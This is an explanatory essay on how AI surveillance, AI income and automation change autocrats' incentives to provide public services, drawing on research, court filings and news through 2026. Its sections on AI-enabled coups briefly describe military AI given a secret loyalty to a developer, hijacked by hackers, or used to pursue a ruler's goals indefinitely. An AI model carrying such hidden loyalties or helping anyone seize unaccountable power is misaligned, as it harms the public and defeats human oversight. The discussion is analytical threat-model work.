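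### Turkey's petition platform

Many autocracies now invite complaints through official websites and apps. China has an online petition system, and Morocco has a platform called Chikaya. Absher in Saudi Arabia and ASAN in Azerbaijan deliver services digitally. In their 2026 policy brief *Reality Check on Donor Expectations*, Sinanoglu and von Schiller count 88 authoritarian regimes with digital government projects.

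One of the largest platforms is CIMER, the communication centre of the Turkish presidency. Sinanoglu and von Schiller classify Turkey as an electoral autocracy. Citizens use CIMER to report petty corruption, ask for social assistance or complain about a broken service, and the centre forwards each petition to the responsible institution. By the government's count, CIMER received 5.5 million petitions in 2025.

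The government publicises petitions that succeed. In one example, a patient complained that a hospital's cancer scanner was broken, and CIMER replied that the hospital had obtained the necessary parts. In another, residents had waited four and a half months for their municipality to act on drug dealing in abandoned buildings, and CIMER announced more police patrols. In a third, officials persuaded two families to let a couple marry. Nobody outside the government can check whether these stories are true or typical.

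Sinanoglu and von Schiller (2025), in *E-Government Tools, Authoritarian Propaganda and Regime Support*, tested how such stories affect people's attitudes to the regime. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they surveyed about 4,600 Turkish adults. A control group read only a neutral description of CIMER. Three other groups also read messages based on published government messages. One group read about problems that CIMER had solved, another about affection for President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and the third about his development projects.

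Reading about solved problems raised people's odds of expressing more trust in the health ministry by 31 per cent. Even among opposition voters, the odds of expressing more trust rose by 36 to 47 per cent for the health ministry, the election council and government institutions overall. When the researchers asked participants to divide an imaginary 40,000 lira (about 1,000 dollars), opposition voters who had read these messages gave CIMER about 1,700 lira more than those in the control group. They might have given less if the money had been real.

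The stories did not make Erdoğan himself look more popular. Among his coalition's supporters, all three kinds of message slightly lowered estimates of his popularity, by 3.5 to 5.3 per cent. Sinanoglu and von Schiller suggest that his supporters may be tired of propaganda, or that petitions remind people how many things have gone wrong.

The experiment measured what the government gains from telling people that CIMER improves services, not whether it does. Publicizing a few repaired scanners effectively could raise trust across the country, including in towns where nobody has answered a petition. If that trust protects the regime from revolt, the ruler has less reason to repair the remaining scanners. But publicity also raises expectations, and people whose petitions go unanswered may become angrier than if nobody had invited them to complain.

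### Monitoring citizens, officials and conditions

Whether monitoring improves government depends largely on what the ruler can do with the information. Air monitors show him where the smog is worst, but they don't help him arrest anyone. He can use the readings to discipline a mayor or close a factory, and citizens benefit if he does. The same should be true of sensors that measure river pollution or water pressure in a town's pipes.

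A state can reuse the data it holds on citizens, and if it knows their politics, it can favour its supporters when providing public services. In 2004 the government of Hugo Chávez in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and distributed the list across the bureaucracy in a program called Maisanta. Xu cites research which found that, after the list came out, the earnings of people identified as opponents fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Critics say that the country's later digital identity card, the Carnet de la Patria, has given government supporters better access to services.

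Petition platforms collect information about problems with public services and about the people who report them. CIMER collects a national identity number with each petition, so when someone reports a broken hospital scanner, the government also learns who complained. It can then send a technician to the hospital, warn the person who complained, or do both. People may accept being identified to get a scanner repaired, but they have more reason to stay silent when the complaint would mean accusing a governor of theft.

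Monitoring officials generally helps citizens when the ruler also dislikes what the officials are doing. He wants to stop a county chief who steals from the treasury, but he may be less interested in stopping one who beats up petitioners and keeps the county quiet. Qin and colleagues also expect better monitoring to make the central government more powerful, because it can take back decisions it used to leave to local governments. That could reduce local abuse while making the country more dependent on the judgement of a few leaders.

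Surveillance of citizens can also weaken the monitoring of officials. When the police use Golden Shield, the national surveillance system, to stop a petitioner on her way to Beijing, they prevent her from telling national leaders what her county government has done.

Even the air monitors were partly a result of public pressure. From 2008 the US embassy in Beijing published hourly readings of fine particles that were typically higher than the official figures. Chinese citizens began to doubt their government's data, and celebrities posted about the smog on Weibo. Greenstone and colleagues write that the government revised its air quality standards in 2012, and later launched its "war on pollution", to meet public demand and win back trust. The monitors were a central part of that campaign. If people had been too afraid to complain, the government would have had less reason to build a system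 that exposed its own officials.

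## Other pressures on a ruler: insiders, taxpayers and foreign rivals

A ruler who has nothing to fear from crowds can still lose power to a general or a foreign army, or run out of money. *Political Competitiveness* (Mulligan and Tsui, 2006) compares governments to firms whose competitors may enter the market. A firm can keep competitors out by satisfying its customers or by making entry difficult, and in the paper's theory every regime does some of each. AI surveillance makes entry harder for a popular movement. A ruler who no longer fears revolt may still have a reason to govern well because of his other rivals, but only if governing well protects him against them.

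### Who removes autocrats

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) examined 316 autocrats who lost power between 1946 and 2008. He left out rulers who died naturally or left office under their country's own rules, such as by losing an election or being succeeded by an heir. He could establish what happened to 303 of the 316.

| How the ruler lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
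| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders include ministers and party colleagues as well as soldiers. Leonid Brezhnev, for example, was an insider when he replaced Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964.

The public played the main part in only about a fifth of these cases, but watching the public may deal with more than a fifth of the danger to a ruler. The table counts only the revolts that succeeded, and revolts may have been rare partly because rulers were paying for police and clinics to prevent them.

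Revolts also became more common relative to coups as a way for autocrats to lose power. In an analysis quoted in The Dish's *It's A Revolutionary Era After All* (2014), the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that coups accounted for as much as half of all removals of autocrats in the 1960s and 1970s but less than 10 per cent in the most recent decade. According to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, the share of autocrats who fell to revolts tripled after the Cold War, from 4 to 12 per cent, and reached a quarter between 2010 and 2012, the years of the Arab Spring. (Svolik's percentages are not directly comparable, because he left out regular departures.) Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, think the end of the Cold War helped to make coups rarer, and note that there are now far fewer military regimes. AI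 surveillance therefore appeared when rulers had more reason than before to worry about revolts.

Fear of a coup gives a ruler less incentive to govern well than fear of a revolt does. A general who could overthrow the ruler wants money, promotions and weapons, and the ruler can pay for them by closing clinics. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues theorize that a ruler who depends on a few powerful people has little reason to provide public goods to keep their support.

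Surveillance of the public can also weaken pressure from insiders, who care about the public when unrest threatens their own position. In Romania in 1989, protests spread across the country after Ceaușescu's last speech. Army officers saw from the crowds that he could not hold on to power, and the army refused to go on using force. If surveillance keeps people off the streets, officers and ministers lose that signal and have less reason to press the ruler for concessions.

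A ruler can also turn surveillance on the insiders. Svolik distinguishes contested autocracy, in which insiders can still threaten to replace the ruler, from established autocracy, in which he has become too strong for them to replace. Only this threat stops him from taking more than his agreed share of power. Insiders have to plot in secret, which becomes much more dangerous if he can read their messages and see who visits whom.

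Better information could in principle help the allies instead. Svolik argues that regular meetings of bodies such as China's Politburo Standing Committee let members check whether the leader is keeping to the rules, which prevents needless confrontations. But surveillance reports usually go to the leader. Established autocrats, whose allies cannot remove them, tend to lose power in other ways. A foreign invasion brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin ruled until he had a stroke. If AI made uprisings rare as well, the main threats to such a ruler would be invasion and old age.

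### What security agents want

Svolik's chapter *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* opens with the philosopher David Hume's observation that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". A ruler who relies on armed men to control everyone else gives those men power over him.

*Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models a ruler who hires a security agent to stop opponents before they organise, but cannot be sure that the agent will concentrate on the job. The agent may divert effort to "politics", using his influence to take a larger share of what the ruler gains from power, or to "corruption", enriching himself in ways that take nothing directly from the ruler, such as accepting bribes from smugglers. In the paper's appendix, the agent chooses how much effort to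 divert and how to divide it between the two.

Dragu and Przeworski find that a ruler is more likely to survive when his security chief can engage only in politics than when the chief can choose between politics and corruption. The ruler and the chief are also both better off when corruption is not an option. This may be surprising, since a corrupt chief might seem preferable to an ambitious one. But corruption harms the ruler because it distracts the chief from protecting him. If a chief has 100 officers and 20 of them spend their days collecting bribes, only 80 are looking for opponents.

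An AI system that checked officers' bank accounts and movements could catch some of those 20. Shopkeepers who had been paying them would benefit, and people would have one less reason to resent the police. But the officers would go back to looking for dissidents. Reducing corruption in the security services can therefore improve people's daily lives and make it harder for them to oppose the government.

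AI may also let a ruler manage with fewer agents, as the slower police hiring in China suggests, which leaves him fewer people to pay and supervise. But the remaining agents may be more dangerous, because whoever runs a central surveillance system can learn as much about the ruler's ministers and family as about his opponents. A ruler can divide the system between rival agencies to protect himself, but then no agency sees everything.

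### Officials who delay, leak or refuse

Most of the people who carry out a government's orders are civil servants. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) points out that their motives differ from those of police and soldiers. They often join to serve local communities, have no training in repression and usually gain nothing personally from it. A clerk who dislikes an order can lose the file, tell a journalist or work slowly.

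Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that officials have some freedom to resist abuses of power in this way because politicians cannot fully observe what officials think or do. States now collect more data about their staff, and AI can combine records that were once kept in separate systems. Leaders can therefore identify and punish many more of the officials they consider disloyal. Nagawa draws on cases from democracies and autocracies, and argues that laws protecting officials' independence should take account of these new uses of data.

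One possible case comes from the United States. In April 2025, Reuters published *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led for President Trump. Two people with knowledge of the matter said Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that DOGE was using AI to search staff messages for hostility to Trump or Musk. Reuters could not confirm that anyone had used the software. The agency denied using AI "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE", but did not directly address surveillance.

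One manager nevertheless told staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." A warning like this can make people more cautious even if the software does not exist.

Software is also likely to work better on officials than on the whole population. Their employer already has their emails, calendars and login records, and the people it is looking for are less rare. Suppose 500 of a ministry's 10,000 officials are obstructing the ruler's orders, and a test correctly classifies 80 per cent of them and 80 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 400 obstructive officials and 1,900 others, so about one in six flagged people would be obstructive. If the police used a test of that accuracy to look for ten organisers among a million people, only about one in 25,000 flagged people would be an organiser.

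Even so, the ministry would lose almost a quarter of its staff, including many competent people, if the ruler dismissed all 2,300. The ruler might prefer to question them first, or to warn them and keep them at work.

The same monitoring could make government more efficient. Suppose software records how long each file stays on each desk, and it flags three officials who have each delayed a school closure for eight months. One is lazy, one is waiting for a bribe, and the third hopes the government will forget about closing the school. In most matters, parents would be glad to see the first two disciplined, but if the third were disciplined too, they would lose her help.

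*Gradual Disempowerment* lists this kind of control among the reasons for states to replace officials with AI, which would not take bribes, build a following or challenge orders out of personal conviction. Less corruption would improve performance. But a government in which no one objects to orders would also carry out bad decisions faster, and the ruler could lose information he needs. Officials who expect software to check their messages for disloyalty have a reason not to report that a policy is failing, so the ruler faces Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma inside his own administration.

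### Rulers who need fewer people to obey

Monitoring can make officials and soldiers more obedient, but the ruler still needs them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that even dictators now rely on soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to produce, which spreads power through society. Advanced AI could replace these people with systems that obey a single person.

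The argument depends on governments widely using AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons design, along with robots that can do a soldier's work. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But no ruler has a robot army yet, and robots that match people at every task would need major technical advances.

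A ruler would benefit from automating his security forces long before the automation was complete. If he needs 1,000 soldiers to fire on a crowd, he has to worry about how many will refuse, whereas if ten drone operators are enough, he can choose people he trusts. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening, so a small automated force might be enough to take or keep power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, suggest that security forces may have become less willing to crack down on protesters. Automation would make a ruler less dependent on their cooperation.

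A ruler with enough AI could use it to replace even his closest allies. He would then no longer need to satisfy the population or a circle of supporters, and Svolik's two largest categories of danger would both shrink.

However, Forethought also describes how the same systems could be turned against a ruler. A developer could give military AI a secret loyalty to himself, or a hacker could take control of it. The ruler would then face possible betrayal by a few engineers instead of hundreds of officers. In a comment on the report, posted under *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, a reader adds that the ruler would have to trust the AI itself, because he could not easily use people to control it at the same time. Autocrats have often been suspicious, and some may keep human soldiers for this reason.

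None of these new dangers would give the ruler much reason to build clinics. He can protect himself against engineers by watching them, paying them well or buying systems from several suppliers. If he no longer needed people's cooperation, the public would therefore lose one of its defences, even if he were no safer overall.

### States that live on oil

A ruler who lives on taxes has a reason to look after taxpayers, as Olson's stationary bandit does. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states' dependence on their citizens made their institutions more responsive. The paper says that the autocracies in South Korea and Taiwan needed investment in education and the rule of law, and that this investment helped turn both countries into democracies after two generations.

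A rentier state needs much less from its people. If it sells enough oil, it can pay its soldiers and allies without taxing anyone, and a literate population adds little to its income. The "resource curse" is the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about AI and the incentives of powerful institutions, Drago and Laine give the example of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth more than 24 trillion dollars in the ground. In 2024 an estimated 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than 2.15 dollars a day.

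Congo is a poor test of the rentier theory because most of its resource wealth is still underground and the country has suffered long wars. Bad government can also make a country look dependent on resources, since a ruler who ruins every other industry has only the mines left to tax.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, offer a better comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country had resource income of slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, when the men who would rule them for decades came to power. In Oman, public services grew rapidly, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept most of the money, and child deaths fell from 263 to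 109, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89.

Eibl and Hertog expect rulers with oil to neglect their people unless something seriously threatens their rule. They argue that credible threats of revolt led most of the Gulf monarchies, and Oman in particular, to build welfare states. If this is right, citizens of oil states depend more on their ruler's fear of revolt, because the ruler has little financial reason to provide services. Surveillance that removed this fear would do more damage there than in a country where the ruler's revenue comes from people's work.

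Oil doesn't always make government worse. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, and its public investment fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Resource income seems to let a government do what it already wanted to do, or what its institutions require.

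Some writers on AI overlook these differences. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This description is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

### States that might live on AI

Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have the same effect as income from oil. AI that could do most jobs would take enormous investment to build, and a few companies and states would probably control it. A government could then tax those companies instead of its workers. It would earn little from educating people nobody wanted to employ, so it would stop paying for schools. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse.

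They think it would be stronger than the resource curse because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and staff its army, while AI could replace them as well. Oil also runs out, which gives governments such as Saudi Arabia's a reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. A rise in the share from corporate taxes would be only a rough warning, since a factory with 5,000 workers pays them too. A clearer warning would be if the companies that paid most of the tax no longer employed many people.

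Another weakness in the comparison with oil is that oil lies under the ruler's own territory, whereas most countries will have to import their chips and their best AI models. A ruler who imports AI can profit from it only by taxing the local companies that use it. The intelligence curse is therefore a more immediate concern for a state with a large AI industry of its own, such as China, than for most other autocracies.

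AI income and AI surveillance affect different motives, and either can work without the other:

| | The ruler needs citizens' work | The ruler has enough other income |
|---|---|---|
| **Revolt is a danger** | He provides services that raise revenue and services that keep people calm | He provides services that keep people calm |
| **Surveillance prevents revolt** | He keeps the services that raise revenue | He has neither reason to provide services |

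Equatorial Guinea's government neglected its people for decades without AI surveillance. China has extensive surveillance, but its government still depends on the work of hundreds of millions of people. If AI took over most of that work, China would move towards the bottom right of the table even if its surveillance did not improve.

Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt could protect people from the intelligence curse as it did in Oman. A ruler who makes concessions under threat can withdraw them later, and a state with advanced AI could detect nearly all major threats and use drones against an armed uprising. They cite Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), who warn that advanced AI could create a "despotic Leviathan", a state with so much surveillance and control that society can no longer restrain it. But Bullock and colleagues also warn of an "absent Leviathan", where companies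 and other groups with powerful AI make the state weaker and less legitimate. AI could therefore weaken a ruler's hold on the country even while ending his dependence on taxpayers.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that economies, cultures and states could all stop serving people once they no longer need human participation, even if nobody plans it. In the most extreme case, even politicians would lose control of the state.

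Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, disputes this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes. He accepts that people would no longer earn wages, but argues that some would still own the companies, land and machines and receive the income from them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. He also doubts that the heads of the leading states and companies would lose power as long as their AI did what they wanted. They would be few enough to agree to limit dangerous competition, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. Because the process would be gradual, people would also have time to understand it and respond.

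These objections are stronger against the claim that everyone would lose power than against the claim that ordinary citizens would. Davidson agrees that states would have less incentive to serve citizens whose work had no economic value, and that power could end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. It makes little difference to a villager who wants a clinic whether a president or an AI system decides not to build it. Owning shares would not reliably protect her either, since an autocrat who controls the courts can confiscate them.

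Taxing AI and sharing the proceeds could prevent poverty, but it would not restore citizens' influence. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to help people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state gains economic power over people who live on its payments. If every adult received 1,000 dollars a month and had no other income, a government that identified a protester on camera could stop her payment the same evening, without sending an officer to her home. AI income would then make surveillance more effective, as well as removing the government's incentive to govern well for the sake of tax revenue from its citizens.

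This remains a forecast, since no government yet gets most of its revenue from AI. A ruler whose citizens still do most of the work would lose money by letting schools collapse.

### War, trade and emigration

A government that serves its people badly may lose a war, its foreign customers or its most skilled citizens. These pressures don't depend on whether people dare to protest, so surveillance cannot remove them directly.

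Foreign intervention removed only 16 of the rulers whom Svolik counted, but rulers may prepare for wars that never come. South Korea and Taiwan redistributed farmland partly because of the communist threat from outside. Rivalry improves services only when they help a country compete, as health care and schooling do when a state needs healthy conscripts and skilled engineers. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition will push states to adopt AI for defence and economic planning, because those that rely on people may fall behind. If so, states that once responded to rivalry by funding schools could fund data centres instead.

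Trade gives a ruler a similarly limited reason to govern well. Garment exporters need functioning ports and workers who are well enough to sew, so a ruler who taxes the exporters has a reason to look after both. If machines sew the garments, he can neglect the workers, although he still needs the ports.

Emigration puts pressure on a ruler when he needs the people who leave. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* calls this voting with one's feet, and warns that people couldn't do it under a single world government. A country that loses its doctors has to treat the remaining ones better or stop them from leaving. Surveillance makes it easier to stop them, since a system that can catch a petitioner buying a ticket to Beijing can also catch a doctor buying a ticket out of the country. The ruler may be happy to let his critics go, especially if he doesn't need their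 work.

### How long a regime without rivals could last

In a 2005 Econlib post previewing the argument of his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that foreign rivals also shorten the life of the worst regimes. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let people in China resume fairly normal lives.

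Caplan asks whether this was inherent in totalitarian rule or just luck. He thinks the main problem is succession, because a regime lasts only if each new leader still believes in it. Leaders could keep their likely successors away from foreign ideas, but their country would then fall dangerously behind freer ones. If they let the successors learn from abroad, some would lose faith in the system. A world government would remove this dilemma, since it would have no rivals to keep up with and there would be no freer country for people to compare it with. Caplan therefore thinks the main political danger is world government, and the main technological danger is any technology that helps solve the succession problem.

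AI might let a ruler's policies outlive him without a human heir. Forethought suggests that the leaders of a successful coup could use AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also mentions technologies that let leaders themselves rule for longer.

Surveillance alone would not be enough, because a regime would also have to prevent quarrels among its leaders and keep its AI under control for generations. Small risks accumulate. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of collapse each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium. To raise the latter to an even chance, it would need to reduce the yearly risk to about 0.07 per cent.

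A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, accepts Caplan's point that a global totalitarian regime could outlast any earlier one because it would have no rivals. But it estimates that the chance of such a regime emerging within a century or two is far below 50 per cent, even if a world government already existed. No world government exists or seems close, so autocrats today still have foreign rivals. Those rivals give them a reason to avoid economic and military failure, but much less reason to provide a clinic to a village that wants one.

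## Where elections and courts still constrain the state

A villager who wants a clinic has another way to demand one if she can vote. She and her neighbours can vote out a government that ignores them, and because the ballot is secret, they don't need to know how many others will join them.

Surveillance weakens an elected government's incentive to govern well only if it also weakens opposition parties, the press, protest or the vote. Suppose a governor expects to win 53 per cent of the vote against a single rival, and closing rural clinics would reduce her share by four percentage points if every voter heard about it. She would lose the election, so she keeps the clinics open. If surveillance makes nurses afraid to talk to reporters and only half the voters hear about the closures, her share falls by two points instead. She can then close the clinics and still win with 51 per cent, even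 though officials count every ballot honestly.

Surveillance weakens the pressure on elected politicians to govern well only if officials collect data on people's political activity and enough of those people then keep quiet or stay away from the polls. There is good evidence that officials in the United States collected such data in 2025 and 2026, and some evidence that people kept quiet. There is much less evidence on whether politicians have become freer to govern badly.

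### Tools for immigration enforcement

Many of the documented American cases involve Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a photograph of someone's face with several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that agents relied on the app during a campaign in Minnesota early in 2026. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests, including those made without a face scan.

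Another app, ELITE, comes from the data company Palantir. It shows agents a map of people they might deport, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current, according to Epstein (2026) in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*.

Local police, businesses and residents' associations run a separate network of cameras that read number plates. The company behind it, Flock Safety, operates in more than 6,000 cities. Police have to record why they search the network, but Sania and colleagues found that the reasons police give are often too vague for a useful audit. Informal data-sharing arrangements have also let federal agencies get around state laws on plate data.

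The government says it uses these powers to enforce immigration law and protect its officers. Epstein, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union and opposes most of this surveillance, accepts that some of the tools have valid police uses with proper safeguards. Mass data collection has a poorer record. After Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's program in 2013, the only success the agency could show Congress was catching one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group, as Ball (2026) recalls in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*.

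Ball thinks AI will remove the agency's old difficulty of analysing so much data in time. In his hypothetical, the FBI uses hundreds of AI-run accounts to join protesters' private chats, then arrests people as cameras recognise them. He argues only that the technology for this already exists. Agents have actually used cruder methods against protesters.

### People who film immigration agents

In January 2026 an agent in Portland, Maine, scanned the face of Colleen Fagan, a social worker who was filming an operation. He told her that the agents had "a nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. DHS replied that it had no database of domestic terrorists, and the acting director of ICE told Congress that no database was tracking American citizens (Joffe-Block, 2026, *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers*).

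Fagan and another observer sued. The judge refused them an emergency order, partly because he had seen no evidence that such a database existed or that their details were in it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection*.

The observers' lawyers then obtained documents and questioned officials. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed in October, says that an agent had created an investigative record on another observer, Carlyn Williams, and that border officers later detained her and her spouse because of that record. Agents also led observers to the observers' own homes to show that they knew the addresses. When one team reported what it was doing, the command centre answered, "Take em home." A department witness testified that agents were allowed to do this.

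This is one side's account, and the lawyers had access to agents from only two of the 24 teams sent to Maine. But it suggests that the department's denial could be literally true and still offer observers little reassurance, because an agent doesn't need a special list of protesters if he can open an ordinary investigative record that border officers can see. Kimery (2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*) draws the same connection from the court records.

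Williams and her spouse stopped observing. Fagan and the other original plaintiff, Elinor Hilton, observed less or took precautions. Hilton parks several blocks from her home and no longer takes her own car when she observes.

In Minneapolis, Michael Khalili asked the state how often law enforcement had looked him up. The state reported two searches before he began observing DHS agents and 55 since March 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026). The day after agents photographed him and his number plate, the government cancelled his membership of Global Entry, a scheme for faster border checks. It restored the membership when a journalist asked about it.

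Khalili also stopped observing, but mainly because prosecutors had charged 15 other activists and his wife feared that agents would arrest him in front of their children. The searches alone had not stopped him. As in Dragu and Lupu's model, people fear surveillance because of what the government might do next.

A few plaintiffs cannot show how many people have gone quiet, and people who sue the government are probably braver than most. However many have, their silence could affect what voters know. When federal officers shot dead another Minneapolis observer, Alex Pretti, in January, officials accused him of domestic terrorism, but bystanders' videos discredited their account. Without those videos, voters might have had only the official version.

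### Lists of suspected voters

Surveillance can also affect the vote more directly. In August 2026 DHS began a search for non-citizens who had voted illegally. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes how the search worked. The department gathered 48.2 million records from sources of doubtful origin and 50.6 million from voter rolls, or from unreliable commercial copies where states refused to share the rolls. Software with unidentified AI tools combined these records into profiles of individuals.

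Immigration officials then tried to remove people who were not suspects, using commercial databases of addresses, location data, family structure and shopping habits that were designed for targeted advertising. Officials had to review at least 40 people, with no more than twelve minutes for each. No federal database records who is a citizen.

Illegal voting is rare, so this search is unreliable for the same reason as a search for dissidents. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the 98.8 million records belongs to a non-citizen who has voted, and that the matching wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. The list would contain at most 9,880 correct entries and about 98,800 mistaken ones.

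The department accepted that there would be errors and said its agents would resolve them through interviews. From the end of August it told agents to prioritise these interviews in nine states, at the time of voter registration and early voting. It also publicised the operations, posting a photograph of an armed officer approaching a home and a video of a named person's arrest. An interview might clear a citizen of suspicion, but it could also discourage her, or a neighbour who saw the video, from voting. Naturalised citizens had most to fear, because the department targeted those who seemed to have voted before they became citizens.

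On 21 October, less than two weeks before the midterm elections, the judge granted an injunction that limited the field operations, according to Stella's *Judge limits DHS voter intimidation efforts targeting alleged noncitizens in nine states* (2026). In June, another judge had blocked a revamped federal tool for checking citizenship because it could remove eligible voters from the rolls, according to AP's *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (2026). Another court had struck down a Justice Department policy of collecting states' unredacted voter data, according to Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*.

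The courts therefore did constrain the government, but only after about seven weeks of interviews, and the injunction would not have reassured voters who never heard of it. It is unknown how many people stayed home instead of voting. There is also no evidence that politicians responded by neglecting the places where these people live, which would link the surveillance to worse government.

### Warrants and bought data

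American police generally need a judge's permission to search someone's home or papers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended this requirement to long-term records of where a person's phone has been. Police who want a month of a protester's location records from her phone company must show a judge why they suspect her of a crime.

But the same department may be able to buy similar information. A weather app, for example, can record a phone's location and sell it to a data broker, who can sell it to the government. Agencies have treated such purchases as outside the warrant rule because nobody is compelled to hand over the data. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate did not.

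Stricter rules on purchases would help, but they would constrain prosecutors more than agents who want to intimidate people. Courts usually penalize an illegal search by refusing to hear the evidence. An agent who looks up an observer's address to stop outside her house never intends to bring evidence to court. The observer would need a law that let her find out about the search and sue over it. Khalili could count the searches in his case only because his state gave him the records.

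### A supplier that refused

A government also depends on the companies that sell it software. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, in 2024. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused to give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

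Anthropic feared that the department would use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The department's spokesman said that it had no interest in doing so and called such surveillance illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Amodei in effect replied that some of it is legal, because the government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. If he is right, a contract for any lawful use would permit this, whatever the department intended when it signed. Amodei did not accuse the department of already using Claude in this way.

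On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic's products a risk to the department's supply chain. The department cancelled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic's refusal prompted these actions, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

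Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August a California judge found that the department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech (EFF, *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority held that a supplier able to change how its model behaves can be a risk even if its motives are noble. The dissenting judge warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the department's demands or face the same label (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, and the case was still open in November (Civil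 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

A supplier's refusal constrains a government only if the government has no alternative. The department gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude, so it evidently expected to manage without it. A government can also download a model and run it on its own computers, where no company can withdraw it. Refusal can still cause delay, and in this case it made a contract negotiation public, which gave voters and Congress a chance to object. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that Congress should protect people's privacy by law rather than leave it to such negotiations.

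### European rules and a judgment against Russia

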